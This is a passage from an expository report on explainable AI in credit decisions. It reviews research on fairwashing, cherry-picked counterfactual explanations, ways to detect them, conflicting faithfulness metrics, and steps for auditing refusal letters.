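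Checking only which factors a text mentions would miss these reversals. The clinical explanations in *NEURON* (2026) covered factors that made up 94% of the total SHAP weight, but a text could do that and still get every direction wrong. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that compares each factor's value, direction and rank with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. It would catch a letter telling Maria that her income had counted against her. But it would pass a letter that described her card balances and credit history correctly and left out the rule that stopped her loan, because that rule was never in the table.

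## Explanations chosen to hide the real basis

Most of the faults described so far can be unintentional, as when a menu of reasons lacks the right one or a language model gets a factor's direction wrong. But a lender whose model treats women worse than men has a motive to give other reasons for its refusals. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for presenting an unfair model as fair with a misleading explanation.

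### Two rules that fit the same decisions

Fairwashing is possible because different rules can produce the same decisions. Suppose a lender's model simply refuses women, and six people apply.

| Applicant | Gender | Career break | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Woman | Yes | Refused |
| Beth | Woman | Yes | Refused |
| Clara | Woman | Yes | Refused |
| David | Man | No | Approved |
| Edward | Man | No | Approved |
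| Frank | Man | No | Approved |

The rules "refuse women" and "refuse anyone who has taken a career break" both fit all six decisions. If the lender gives career breaks as its reason, nobody can disprove it from these decisions alone.

A seventh applicant, Grace, has never taken a career break, and the lender refuses her too. The career-break rule would approve her, but it still matches six of the seven decisions, or 86%. It also makes the lender look fairer, because it would approve one of the four women, while the lender approves none.

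Any simple description of a complicated model gets some decisions wrong, and the lender could say so in its defense, but here the errors also make the lender look fairer. A rule that matched every decision would approve the same men and women as the model, so it couldn't understate the difference in their approval rates. It could still give the wrong reason for that difference, as the career-break rule did for the first six applicants.

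### How closely a misleading explanation can match

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the term "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019) and measured how far the practice could go. They trained one model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and another on Florida criminal records to predict who would reoffend. They then searched for short lists of if-then rules that would explain the models' results to a hypothetical group of people who had complained of unfair treatment.

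The researchers judged each list by its fidelity and its unfairness. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the list gives the same result as the model. Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get a particular result. If a model predicted a high income for 25% of men and 12% of women, its unfairness would be 0.13. The researchers picked the list with the highest fidelity among those with no more than half of the model's unfairness.

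| Data | Fidelity | Model's unfairness | Explanation's unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| Reoffending | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

The reoffending list contradicted the model for one person in four, which would be hard to defend to a careful auditor. The income list is more worrying because the researchers found that gender was the second most important factor in the model but the least important in the list that supposedly explained it.

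Individual explanations were even easier to produce. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected and who were in parts of the data where it treated men and women differently. For every woman, they found a list that gave her the same result as the model but showed no difference between the men and women most like her. This was a weak requirement because each list only had to match the model's result for one person.

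*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to four datasets, several kinds of model and four definitions of unfairness. Explanations with less than half of the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. Explanations built without any attempt to look fair had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit card result is less impressive because those models already treated men and women almost equally, with a difference of only 2 or 3 percentage points on the simplest definition of unfairness.

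High fidelity is weak evidence that an explanation is honest. The misleading explanations had about the same fidelity for people the researchers hadn't used to build them, so testing them on new people would be unlikely to expose them. Fidelity often stayed high on other models too. One explanation built for a neural network had a fidelity of 95% on that network and 93–95% on three other kinds of model.

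### Models that behave alike but have different explanations

These explanations were separate rules that imitated a model. A provider could instead alter the model itself so that a standard explanation method gives a misleading result. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that for any model there is another that gives the same results on all realistic data but produces almost any desired explanation. The proof covers several methods that measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its inputs. It assumes that real data make up only a small part of all theoretically possible combinations of inputs.

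Their loan example shows why this works. The model discriminates heavily against women. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so income and tax always move together, and the model can give them large weights that cancel out for every real applicant. The decisions still depend mostly on gender, but the explanation presents income and tax as the important factors, because the method in effect measures what would happen if someone's income changed and their tax didn't, which never occurs.

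In tests with images, the researchers made the explanations look like the number 42, while the models' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

They also proposed counting only the kinds of change that occur in real data. In the loan example, this remedy gave the unaltered model and the altered one the same explanation. It also made the image explanations considerably harder to manipulate, although the calculation for one set of images took about 48 hours on four powerful processors. These results show that some widely used methods are easy to manipulate, but not that all of them are.

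### Choosing a convenient explanation

A provider can hide the real basis of a decision by choosing among several true explanations, without building anything false. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) distinguish this from manipulation that alters the model or its data. As an example of the latter, they cite work from 2020 in which Slack and colleagues built biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. A provider that leaves the model alone can instead exploit disagreement among explanation methods by choosing the method, setting or repeated run that gives the most convenient answer, which is still technically correct.

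They illustrate the second kind with a refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset, for whom they compared ten ways of generating a counterfactual explanation. One changed only the applicant's bank account, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 factors, including sex. The third doesn't prove that sex mattered, since changing the bank account alone was enough to reverse the refusal. But a bank could truthfully cite either the bank account or the investments to this applicant, whichever it preferred.

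Such a choice becomes deceptive when it hides something the person needed to know. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a lender tells Alice that she would have got her loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. The lender never tells her that she would also have got the loan the first time if she had been a man.

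Goethals and colleagues identify avoiding liability as one incentive to hide the real basis of a decision. A company might hide discrimination or shift blame, for example by attributing a self-driving car's accident to human error instead of a design flaw. Profit is another incentive. An employer could tell rejected applicants that they needed to know Python, and earn money from an advertisement for a Python course next to the explanation.

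Providers might also want to promote their beliefs or keep certain people away. A lender could advise applicants it favors to request a slightly smaller loan, and advise others to raise their income by an unrealistic amount. An audit of the model alone would miss this discrimination, because the model could be fair while the advice was not. These scenarios are all imagined, but they show that a provider may have reasons to mislead even when nothing is wrong with its model.

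Providers have to select among explanations, since nobody wants to read every true counterfactual. Hinns and colleagues therefore define an explanation as cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own criterion. Alice's lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes, and "if you had been a man" requires only one change.

A provider can get around even this clear definition by announcing its criterion after seeing the options. In another of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The lender would have approved her if she were a man earning €28,000, or if she were 31 and earned €26,000 in a permanent job. The first option changes fewer factors, but the second is closer to her actual situation by a standard measure of distance. Both criteria are respectable, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning gender could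 say that it always uses distance.

### What recipients can find out alone and together

Someone who gets a single explanation may be able to check that it is true, but this won't show it was the real reason. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) simulates how well a dishonest decision-maker could mislead recipients with statements they can verify. It uses the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, whom a system labels as at high or low risk of reoffending.

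Each justification could include up to three facts about the defendant, but not race, sex or age, and past records had to support it. For example, a justification might be that people with the same type of charge and two earlier juvenile convictions had reoffended significantly less often than defendants in general.

In more than 68% of the 1,235 test cases, the researchers could find something in the defendant's record to justify either label, so the decision-maker could choose the label first and look for a supporting statistic afterwards. Even when a system ranked defendants purely by race, the researchers could justify 88% of its decisions without mentioning race.

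If defendants share their cases, they can check whether other people who fit the same justification got the same label. Zhou and Joachims calculated how often those labels matched, on average, for four systems, first without race as a possible reason and then with it.

| System | Decisions with a supporting justification | Same label, race excluded | Same label, race allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk predictions | 92% | 67% | 69% |
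| Ranking by race | 88% | 62% | 92% |
| Perfect predictions | 92% | 67% | 68% |
| Random labels | 83% | 50% | 50% |

Sharing cases exposes contradictions. When race was excluded, 38% of the people who fit a typical justification from the racist system got the opposite label. But the figure was still 33% for a system that predicted reoffending perfectly. Short justifications leave out so much that they conflict even when nobody is hiding anything, and the researchers found no obvious rate of conflict that would prove bad faith.

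Allowing race as a reason was far more revealing. It raised the figure for the racist system from 62% to 92% and barely changed the others. Auditors can run this comparison without official explanations, but they need the decisions and the facts about each person, including race. A group of recipients could collect this information only if enough of them agreed to share their details. A real discriminatory system would also probably combine race with other factors, which would make the increase smaller.

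The study had no human participants. The 68% measures how often a decision-maker could give a short, true justification, relevant to the recipient, for either label, on the assumption that people will accept any such justification. Some recipients would surely still object.

### Detecting a misleading explanation

An explanation that understates a difference between groups must make different mistakes about each group. The career-break rule made such a mistake when it predicted approval for Grace, a woman the lender had refused. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) based a test on this in *Washing The Unwashable*. For each group, an auditor calculates how often the explanation wrongly predicts an approval or a refusal. If the two groups' error rates differ by more than a set limit, the auditor treats the explanation as suspect. The auditor needs people's data, the decisions they received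 and access to the explanation, but does not need access to the model.

The researchers also tested a provider that knows about the check and tries to pass it. One model trained on the Florida records had a difference of 21.4 percentage points between racial groups. With a loose limit, the provider could pass with an explanation that showed no difference. With a limit half as large, the smallest difference it could show was 10.7 points, which still hid half of the real difference. Auditors can tighten the limit further, but they will then accuse honest providers more often, because those providers' explanations also make somewhat uneven mistakes.

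A smaller difference isn't proof of dishonesty either. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A simple rule reproduces 90% of the approvals in each group and wrongly approves 10% of the refusals. The difference it shows is then

explanation's difference = model's difference × (share of approvals reproduced − share of refusals wrongly approved)

which is 20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 16 percentage points. The rule approves 58% of men and 42% of women, so the lender looks fairer even though nobody tried to make it look that way. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect explanation of an unfair model always has this effect if its error rates are the same for both groups. If the error rates differ, the effect can be larger or smaller, or even go the other way.

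Convenient selection is harder to detect because the explanation is true. Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely identify it even with full access to the procedure. The quality of valid counterfactuals for the same person often varies more than it differs between honest and cherry-picked ones. The researchers recommend requiring providers to follow standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on detection afterwards. A lender that had to choose its selection criterion in advance couldn't switch to distance after seeing that the other option mentioned gender.

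A provider might also give auditors different answers from the ones it gives the public. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) examines a regulator that compares the data a platform supplies with data it collects independently. The regulator can easily detect manipulation if it knows how closely the two datasets should match, but has no defence if it doesn't know and has to rely on the platform's data.

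Another approach is for a lender to use cryptography to commit to a model without revealing it, then prove mathematically that both the decision and the explanation came from that model. This would stop the lender from showing auditors a different model. But the altered models that Anders and colleagues describe would still pass this check, because their misleading explanations come from the model in use. The lender could also still choose among explanation methods unless it had committed to one in advance.

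The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups, because the model could behave fairly whenever an explanation method queries it and unfairly with real applicants. To do this, the model must be able to tell the queries from real applications. It often can with the artificial profiles used by LIME and SHAP, but not if auditors use realistic applications that it can't distinguish from real ones.

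The survey also overstates some earlier research. It first credits Anders and colleagues with proving that no method in a broad class can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones, but later describes their work as specific constructions, not a universal impossibility theorem. The later description is accurate, and the remedy in their paper is itself a post-hoc method.

Popoola and Sheppard also say that the 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues includes a theoretical analysis of which models are open to fairwashing. That paper contains definitions, an algorithm and experiments, but no such analysis. Popoola and Sheppard list the paper by Shamsabadi and colleagues under "detection impossibility", although its main contribution is a way to detect fairwashing. The paper's impossibility claim is that the risk of fairwashing cannot be removed entirely while the model is unfair.

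### Evidence of deliberate use

None of these studies documents a company deliberately misleading people in this way. They use public datasets, simulations and imagined scenarios, so they show what a dishonest provider could do but not how many providers do it. The real cases described earlier don't show deliberate deception either. The gaps that Massachusetts alleged in Earnest's menus could have resulted from neglect as easily as from intent, and the researchers who tested Facebook's advertising explanations didn't think the company was misleading users on purpose.

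The lack of documented cases in this research is only mildly reassuring, because successful deception would look like an ordinary explanation to the recipient. Proving intent would usually require internal records, such as a message showing that staff saw an explanation that mentioned gender and decided to send a different one.

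## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

The usual way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to turn it into a prediction about the model and test it. If high card balances raised Maria's score, lowering the balances in her file and rerunning the model should give a lower score. There are many ways to choose such changes and grade the results, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

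### Three formulas

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019). It grades a feature attribution by how well its numbers predict changes in the score:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

Here x is the person's file and s(x) is the model's score for it. A higher score must mean stronger support for the result being explained, so for a refusal the score could be the probability of default. I is the list of amounts the tester subtracts from the factors, so x − I is the altered file and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall in the score. φ is the list of weights in the explanation. Multiplying each weight by the amount subtracted from its factor and adding the results gives φ·I, the fall the explanation predicts. E is the average over all the changes the tester tries.

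Suppose an explanation attributes 0.1 percentage points of risk to each percentage point of card use. If the tester lowers card use by 20 points, the explanation predicts that the risk will fall by 2 points. If the risk falls by 3 points instead, the error is 1 and the squared error is also 1. An explanation that predicts every change exactly has an infidelity of 0.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness grade a list of named factors, R, which needs no weights. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language-processing models:

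sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much the score drops when the tester keeps only the named factors. A smaller drop is better, because those factors should be enough to support the result. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the tester removes the named factors and keeps the rest. A larger drop is better, because the result should depend on the named factors. DeYoung and colleagues worked with text, where a tester can delete words, but a loan file needs some value for income, so the tester has to replace it, for example with the average.

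Testers normally apply all three formulas to the model's score, and Maria's letter could do well on them because it describes her score accurately. Applying comprehensiveness to the whole decision process would reveal the problem. Let s be 1 if the lender refuses and 0 if it approves. If Maria's card balances are replaced with a typical approved applicant's, she is still refused, so an explanation that names the balances has a comprehensiveness of 0. If the loan amount is replaced with $10,000, she is approved, so an explanation that names the amount has a comprehensiveness of 1.

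### One model, opposite verdicts

In an invented model, an applicant's refusal score starts at 0.05. It rises by 0.6 if the applicant has factor A (such as a missed payment), factor B (such as an unpaid court judgment) or both, and by 0.3 if the applicant has factor C (such as high card use). An applicant with all three scores 0.95.

One explanation names A as the reason and another names C.

| Factor named | Score with only that factor | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without that factor | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
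|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The two measures rank A and C differently, and neither result is a mistake. A ranks first on sufficiency because it produces most of the score on its own. C ranks first on comprehensiveness because nothing makes up for its loss, whereas B keeps the score up when A is removed.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on which combinations of factors the tester removes. Shapley values for this applicant are 0.3 for each factor. Another attribution might give each factor the fall that follows from removing it alone, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C. If the tester removes one factor at a time, the second attribution has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.06. If the tester also removes the factors in pairs and all together, the second attribution has 0.10 and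 the Shapley values have 0.05, because the second attribution doesn't account for the large fall that follows from removing both A and B.

Yeh and colleagues showed that many explanation methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. A tester who chooses the changes may therefore also determine which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey cite a related proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness and weights that add up to the total.

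Shanklin and colleagues prove that all three measures can conflict at once. Their model has four factors, and adding a factor never lowers the score, so the conflict doesn't depend on the model behaving strangely. They compare three attributions. When a measure needs a list of factors, they use the two with the largest weights.

| Weights for the four factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
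|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one of the three measures. The attribution with a perfect infidelity score exactly predicts the effect of removing any single factor, but it scores worst on the other two measures.

### Comparisons, assessment and combination

Shanklin and colleagues break each measure down into three choices the tester makes: which altered files to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number. They describe eight existing measures this way.

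| Measure | Comparison | Assessment | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Change the input in chosen ways | Small error in the predicted fall | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of factors | Larger falls for sets with larger total weights | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the named factors | Large fall | Single result |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Alter the top factor, then the top two, and so on | Large fall | Average |
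| Prediction gap on important factors | Disturb the top factors | Large change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the named factors | Small fall | Single result |
| Insertion | Restore the top factor, then the top two, and so on | High score | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant factors | Disturb everything except the top factors | Small change in either direction | Average |

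The first two measures test whether the weights match the model's responses. The next three test whether the result depends on the important factors, and the last three test whether those factors are enough to support it.

Doubling every weight in an attribution leaves its faithfulness correlation the same, because the relative weights haven't changed, but can make its infidelity score much worse. Infidelity is therefore a better test for a chart that shows an applicant "card balances added 4 points" than for one that only shows which factors mattered most. It can't be used on an ordinary refusal letter, because the letter contains no weights.

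*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) distinguishes explanation methods that find a compact set of sufficient evidence from those that find broader evidence. It warns that common tests can penalise a method unfairly because the amount of information they remove depends on how the method spreads its weights.

### Deciding what the explanation claims

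Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is "incompletely specified" until someone specifies what an explanation claims. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. An explanation's form doesn't determine what it claims. In the example above, naming A is largely accurate if it means that A was enough to produce the result, but false if it means that the result depended on A.

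Shanklin and colleagues reject two other explanations for the disagreement among the eight measures they examine. The first is that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, for example whether an explanation has to match the model's internal calculations or only its responses. But all eight measures judge an explanation by the model's responses, so they share a standard of accuracy. The second is that the measures are imperfect attempts to measure the same quantity, like two thermometers that give different readings in one room. But each measure defines a different quantity even when calculated perfectly, so calculating them more accurately wouldn't make them agree.

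This argument fits the A, B and C example well, and adding a threshold shows what it means for an applicant. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.5, A is enough for a refusal by itself and C isn't. No single correction would reverse the refusal, so an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to hear about both A and B. If the lender refuses anyone above 0.7, neither A nor C is enough alone. Correcting C would bring the applicant down to 0.65 and reverse the refusal, while correcting A would change nothing, so the applicant needs to hear about C.

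Shanklin and colleagues propose choosing a measure by looking at the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They try this on the Wells Fargo procedure for refusal notices. They show that, for notices of a fixed length, choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values is the same as maximising a version of faithfulness correlation. The bank's researchers were therefore using a standard of faithfulness without describing it as one. This standard can keep the most useful corrections out of a notice, as the earlier example of joint effects showed.

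The framework is mainly useful for making a tester state the claim before grading the explanation. A lender that reports "our explanations are 90% faithful" without stating the claim has told readers little. The framework doesn't provide a better rule to replace the procedure, and it covers only tests that change the model's inputs while leaving the model fixed. This excludes methods that remove a factor and retrain the model.

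### The case that some measures are simply better

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) argue in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* that a good measure should at least distinguish a real explanation from a random one, and that testers should use the measures that do this best.

The researchers used two kinds of text classifier, BERT and a smaller network called a CNN, on three collections of film reviews and news. For each text, they paired an explanation from an established method with one that gave every word a random importance, then checked which got the better score. They did this 8,000 times for each classifier and collection. A measure that assigned scores at random would rate the real explanation higher half the time.

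| Measure | Chose the real explanation, BERT | Chose the real explanation, CNN | Average model runs per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance and probability | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the decision changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

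Chan and colleagues conclude that testers should always use comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were the most accurate measures on average and also fast. The last measure did so badly mainly because the real and random explanations often tied. Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually fail.

Even the best measure chose the random explanation about a quarter of the time. The measure may not be wrong in all of these cases, since an established method can also produce a bad explanation. Chan and colleagues assume this is uncommon but can't check, because nobody knows the correct explanations for these classifiers.

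The test is good for ruling measures out but less useful for choosing among those that pass. The two recommended measures gave opposite results for A and C, so a tester who follows the advice and uses both still has to decide what to do when they conflict. The ranking could also mislead someone who cares about decisions. The two measures of whether the decision changes did poorly at spotting random explanations, but a refused applicant may want to know whether the decision would change.

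Random explanations are also a useful baseline for testing explanation methods, though an easy one to beat. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) hid the inputs to 30 sales forecasts both in order of their supposed importance and in random order. The forecasts got much worse, much faster, with the first order. If the order had made no difference, a gap this large would have appeared less than once in 1,000 tries.

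An explanation method can beat random order and still make large errors. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) graded SHAP and LIME on a scale where random explanations score about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on data about Californian house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 on data about wine quality. Both methods clearly beat chance on both datasets, but someone who had tested them only on house prices would have overestimated how well they work on wine quality.

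### Tests with a known right answer

A stricter test uses a model simple enough that the tester knows the correct explanation. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues at the US bank Capital One ran such a test in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023). In their model, each factor contributes its value multiplied by a fixed weight, so the correct explanation follows directly from the formula. They then shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the cases, so that these cases had explanations belonging to other cases.

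A sound measure should fall steadily as the shuffling increases. Only one of the three measures tested did. It disturbs factors in order of importance and tracks how much worse the model performs. A second, which compares the overall shape of different sets of explanations, hardly changed until half of them were in the wrong place. The third, the prediction gap on important factors, didn't fall steadily either.

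Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested fidelity metrics using decision trees trained on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. To explain a result, they marked every pixel the tree had checked to reach it. They considered these explanations perfect, so every metric should have given a perfect score, but none did.

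| Measure | Perfect score | Plain black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Region perturbation is another name for the area over the perturbation curve, and faithfulness estimate is a version of faithfulness correlation that alters one region at a time. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these measures aren't reliable enough for real use.

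The spread between the results is worrying, but the test doesn't fully support the conclusion. A path through a tree correctly describes which factors the tree checked, and this can differ from how the score responds to changes. Suppose a tree calculates the invented score from earlier by checking A first. Since A is present, it skips B and checks C, so the path is A and C. Removing both leaves B, and the score falls from 0.95 to 0.65, a comprehensiveness of 0.30. Naming A and B instead gives 0.60, although the tree never checked B for this applicant. The correct account of the path gets the lower result because comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when the named factors are removed, not whether the tree checked them.

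The same goes for the weights. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues weighted each pixel by how useful it had been for sorting images when the tree was trained, which may not match its effect on one image. Another problem with region perturbation is that it averages how far the model's output falls, and a perfect explanation doesn't guarantee an average fall of 1.

Known answers can also be wrong when researchers control only the data. They might generate loan records in which default depends only on debts, train a model on them and mark down any explanation that names postal area. But if debts vary by area, the model may have learned to use postal area, in which case an explanation that names it is faithful. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with models that researchers build by hand, so they know how each model uses the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for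 the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) finds that most existing tests for tables of data, the kind lenders use, either define the right answer without reference to the model or work only with particular explanation methods.

### Altered inputs unlike any real case

Almost all of these measures require the tester to remove or alter factors, which can create an input unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, a tester might set an applicant's income to zero but leave a large mortgage and a senior job title in place. If the model's score then changes, the tester can't tell whether it changed because income matters or because the file makes no sense.

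The results for decision trees suggest how serious this can be. Blacking out part of an image leaves it looking fairly ordinary if the background is already black, but on a textured background it creates a hole of a kind that never appeared in training. With textured backgrounds, faithfulness correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.30 and infidelity rose sharply, although region perturbation barely changed.

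The choice of what replaces removed pixels also affects how explanation methods rank. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs. They first removed the pixels each method marked as most important and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. The ranking changed considerably depending on whether they replaced the pixels with black, an average colour, random noise or something else.

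They prove that this happens even with the simplest models. In an invented example, a score is 2a + b, and a person has a = 1 and b = 5. Replacing a with zero lowers the score by 2 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 5, so an explanation should rank b first. If the tester instead adds random noise of the same typical size to each, the changes in a move the score twice as much as the changes in b, so a should rank first. The first test measures how much each factor contributes to the score, and the second measures how sensitive the score is to each factor. Shapley values and LIME's slopes differ in the same way. A tester who picks zeros or noise for convenience is also choosing which of the two to measure, perhaps without noticing.

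Insertion, which starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, gave much more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the stability may largely reflect how quickly a method restores a recognisable image. When they removed pixels instead, 80% of the score came from fairly realistic images.

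None of the replacements tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic. Blurring looks natural but leaves some of the information, while a black patch removes all of it but looks unnatural. Replacements designed for each model did better on both counts but didn't end the trade-off. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses newly generated image content as the replacement, also to remove the information while keeping the image realistic.

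Realistic replacements also have a drawback when factors move together, as rent and income did in an earlier example. Only a file with a low income and a high rent would show which of the two the model uses, and no such applicant exists. Unrealistic files have a different weakness, which Anders and colleagues exploited with their altered models. A sensible tester might therefore use unrealistic files to find out what the model's formula contains and realistic ones to find out what affects actual applicants.

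Much of this evidence comes from images because researchers designed many of the measures for them. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, had to reformat each record as an image, with factors in place of pixels, to run one standard measure. They tested LIME, SHAP and a simpler removal method on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on how complex the data was and how its values were distributed. It didn't consistently follow how well the models predicted, so a model that is usually right can still come with poor explanations.

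### How often the measures disagree

The largest recent comparison, *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), applied 17 measures to 13 explanation methods for models that process documents such as forms and receipts. Five of the faithfulness measures, including sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, ranked the methods in much the same order, but another correlated only moderately with the rest, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

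Infidelity and monotonicity didn't correlate with any of the other measures. They also failed to separate good methods from bad ones, and Saifullah and colleagues call them unreliable. This supports the view that some measures are worse than others, rather than just testing a different claim. The finding may not hold for other kinds of data, though, since Chan and colleagues found their version of monotonicity nearly as good as sufficiency on text. Agreement between measures isn't independent confirmation, because most of them remove or replace factors and record how the output changes, so they could share the same mistakes.

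*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared its own measure with five established ones on tabular data. The new measure uses the explanations to build a predictor and checks how well that predictor reproduces the model's results on unseen cases. Across all the datasets and models together, the new measure had a correlation of 0.63 with faithfulness correlation and only 0.12 with infidelity. For a single dataset and model, which is the setting in which someone would choose an explanation method, the figures were 0.45 and 0.43. A single published figure for agreement between measures can therefore be misleading, because it may depend heavily on whether the results are pooled.

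Even two versions of the same measure can give different scores. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) used three methods to explain 100 cases from each of three credit datasets, then scored the explanations with a standard faithfulness measure and a rank-based version of it. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. Measures disagree more about language models' stated reasons. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two tests gave opposite results for 48% of explanations in one set of questions.

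A measure's settings can affect the results as much as the choice of measure. Barr and colleagues examined the prediction gap on important factors for a spam detection model, a measure that requires the tester to choose how many of the top factors to disturb. One version of an explanation method ranked first with up to 11 factors disturbed, another with 12 to 41, and a third with more than 41. There is no theoretical basis for choosing the right number. With one common way of disturbing the factors, random numbers ranked above one of the real explanations.

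## Auditing the explanations and removing the mismatch

A rule outside the model stopped Maria's loan, so checking her letter against the model's score wouldn't have caught the letter's error. To catch errors like this, an auditor has to compare the letters with the whole decision process. Some of this work requires access to the model, but outsiders can do part of it with only a set of letters.

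### An audit in steps

The auditor first writes down what the letter asserts, as a claim that could be proved false. Maria's letter gives "card balances" and "length of credit history" as reasons for a refusal, so the auditor tests whether the refusal depended on those two factors. Some letters can be read in more than one way. In *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, Berman found that "the assessment" in the Swedish letter could mean the estimate of how near someone was to the job market or the judgement that the scheme suited them. The auditor should test every reading that a recipient could reasonably adopt.

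Next, the auditor reconstructs the decision process, from the input data to any human involvement. The auditor can check the reconstruction by running stored cases through it. A reconstruction with only the lender's model and the 15% threshold would approve Maria, so her recorded refusal would show that a step was missing. Without stored cases, the auditor has to rely on documents and interviews, which can reveal faults such as the fixed first factor in the Swedish letters but can't show how many letters were wrong.

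The auditor then checks whether the letter can report each stage of the decision process. Software that reads only the model's output can't report a fixed rule, and a template needs a field for thresholds to show them. This check can reveal a fault in thousands of letters before anyone tests individual cases.

An auditor can check whether the same reason always comes first using only the letters. Suppose a different factor matters most for one person in ten. If the letters were accurate, the chance that 30 randomly chosen ones would all begin with the same reason would be about 4%. Such a result is therefore suspicious, although one factor might really dominate every case. The check is more revealing if the letters went to people in very different situations, such as jobseekers who had been out of work for two weeks and for five years. The auditor should also look for reasons that never appear.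 If a lender scores applicants' colleges but no letter mentions one, the menu of reasons may not include it.

The most informative step is to change factors and rerun the decision. The auditor improves the factors named in the letter, then the others, and records which changes reverse the result. In Maria's case, improving either of the named factors would leave the refusal in place. The auditor also has to change factors in combination, because when two factors are each enough for a refusal, improving only one won't reverse it. Twenty factors form only 190 pairs, but 1,000 variables form 499,500, so for a large model the auditor would have to group related variables first.

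The auditor should also run the explanation software several times on the same file. If the leading reason changes, the reasons in the applicant's letter depended partly on chance. Running it again with a different but defensible comparison group would show how much the reasons depend on that choice.

Finally, the auditor records failures by type: false reasons, missing reasons, accurate reasons for the wrong stage, misleading wording, and reasons that change between runs. A lender that learns only that 8% of its letters are wrong doesn't know whether to fix the menu, the letter software or the wording.

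| Step | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
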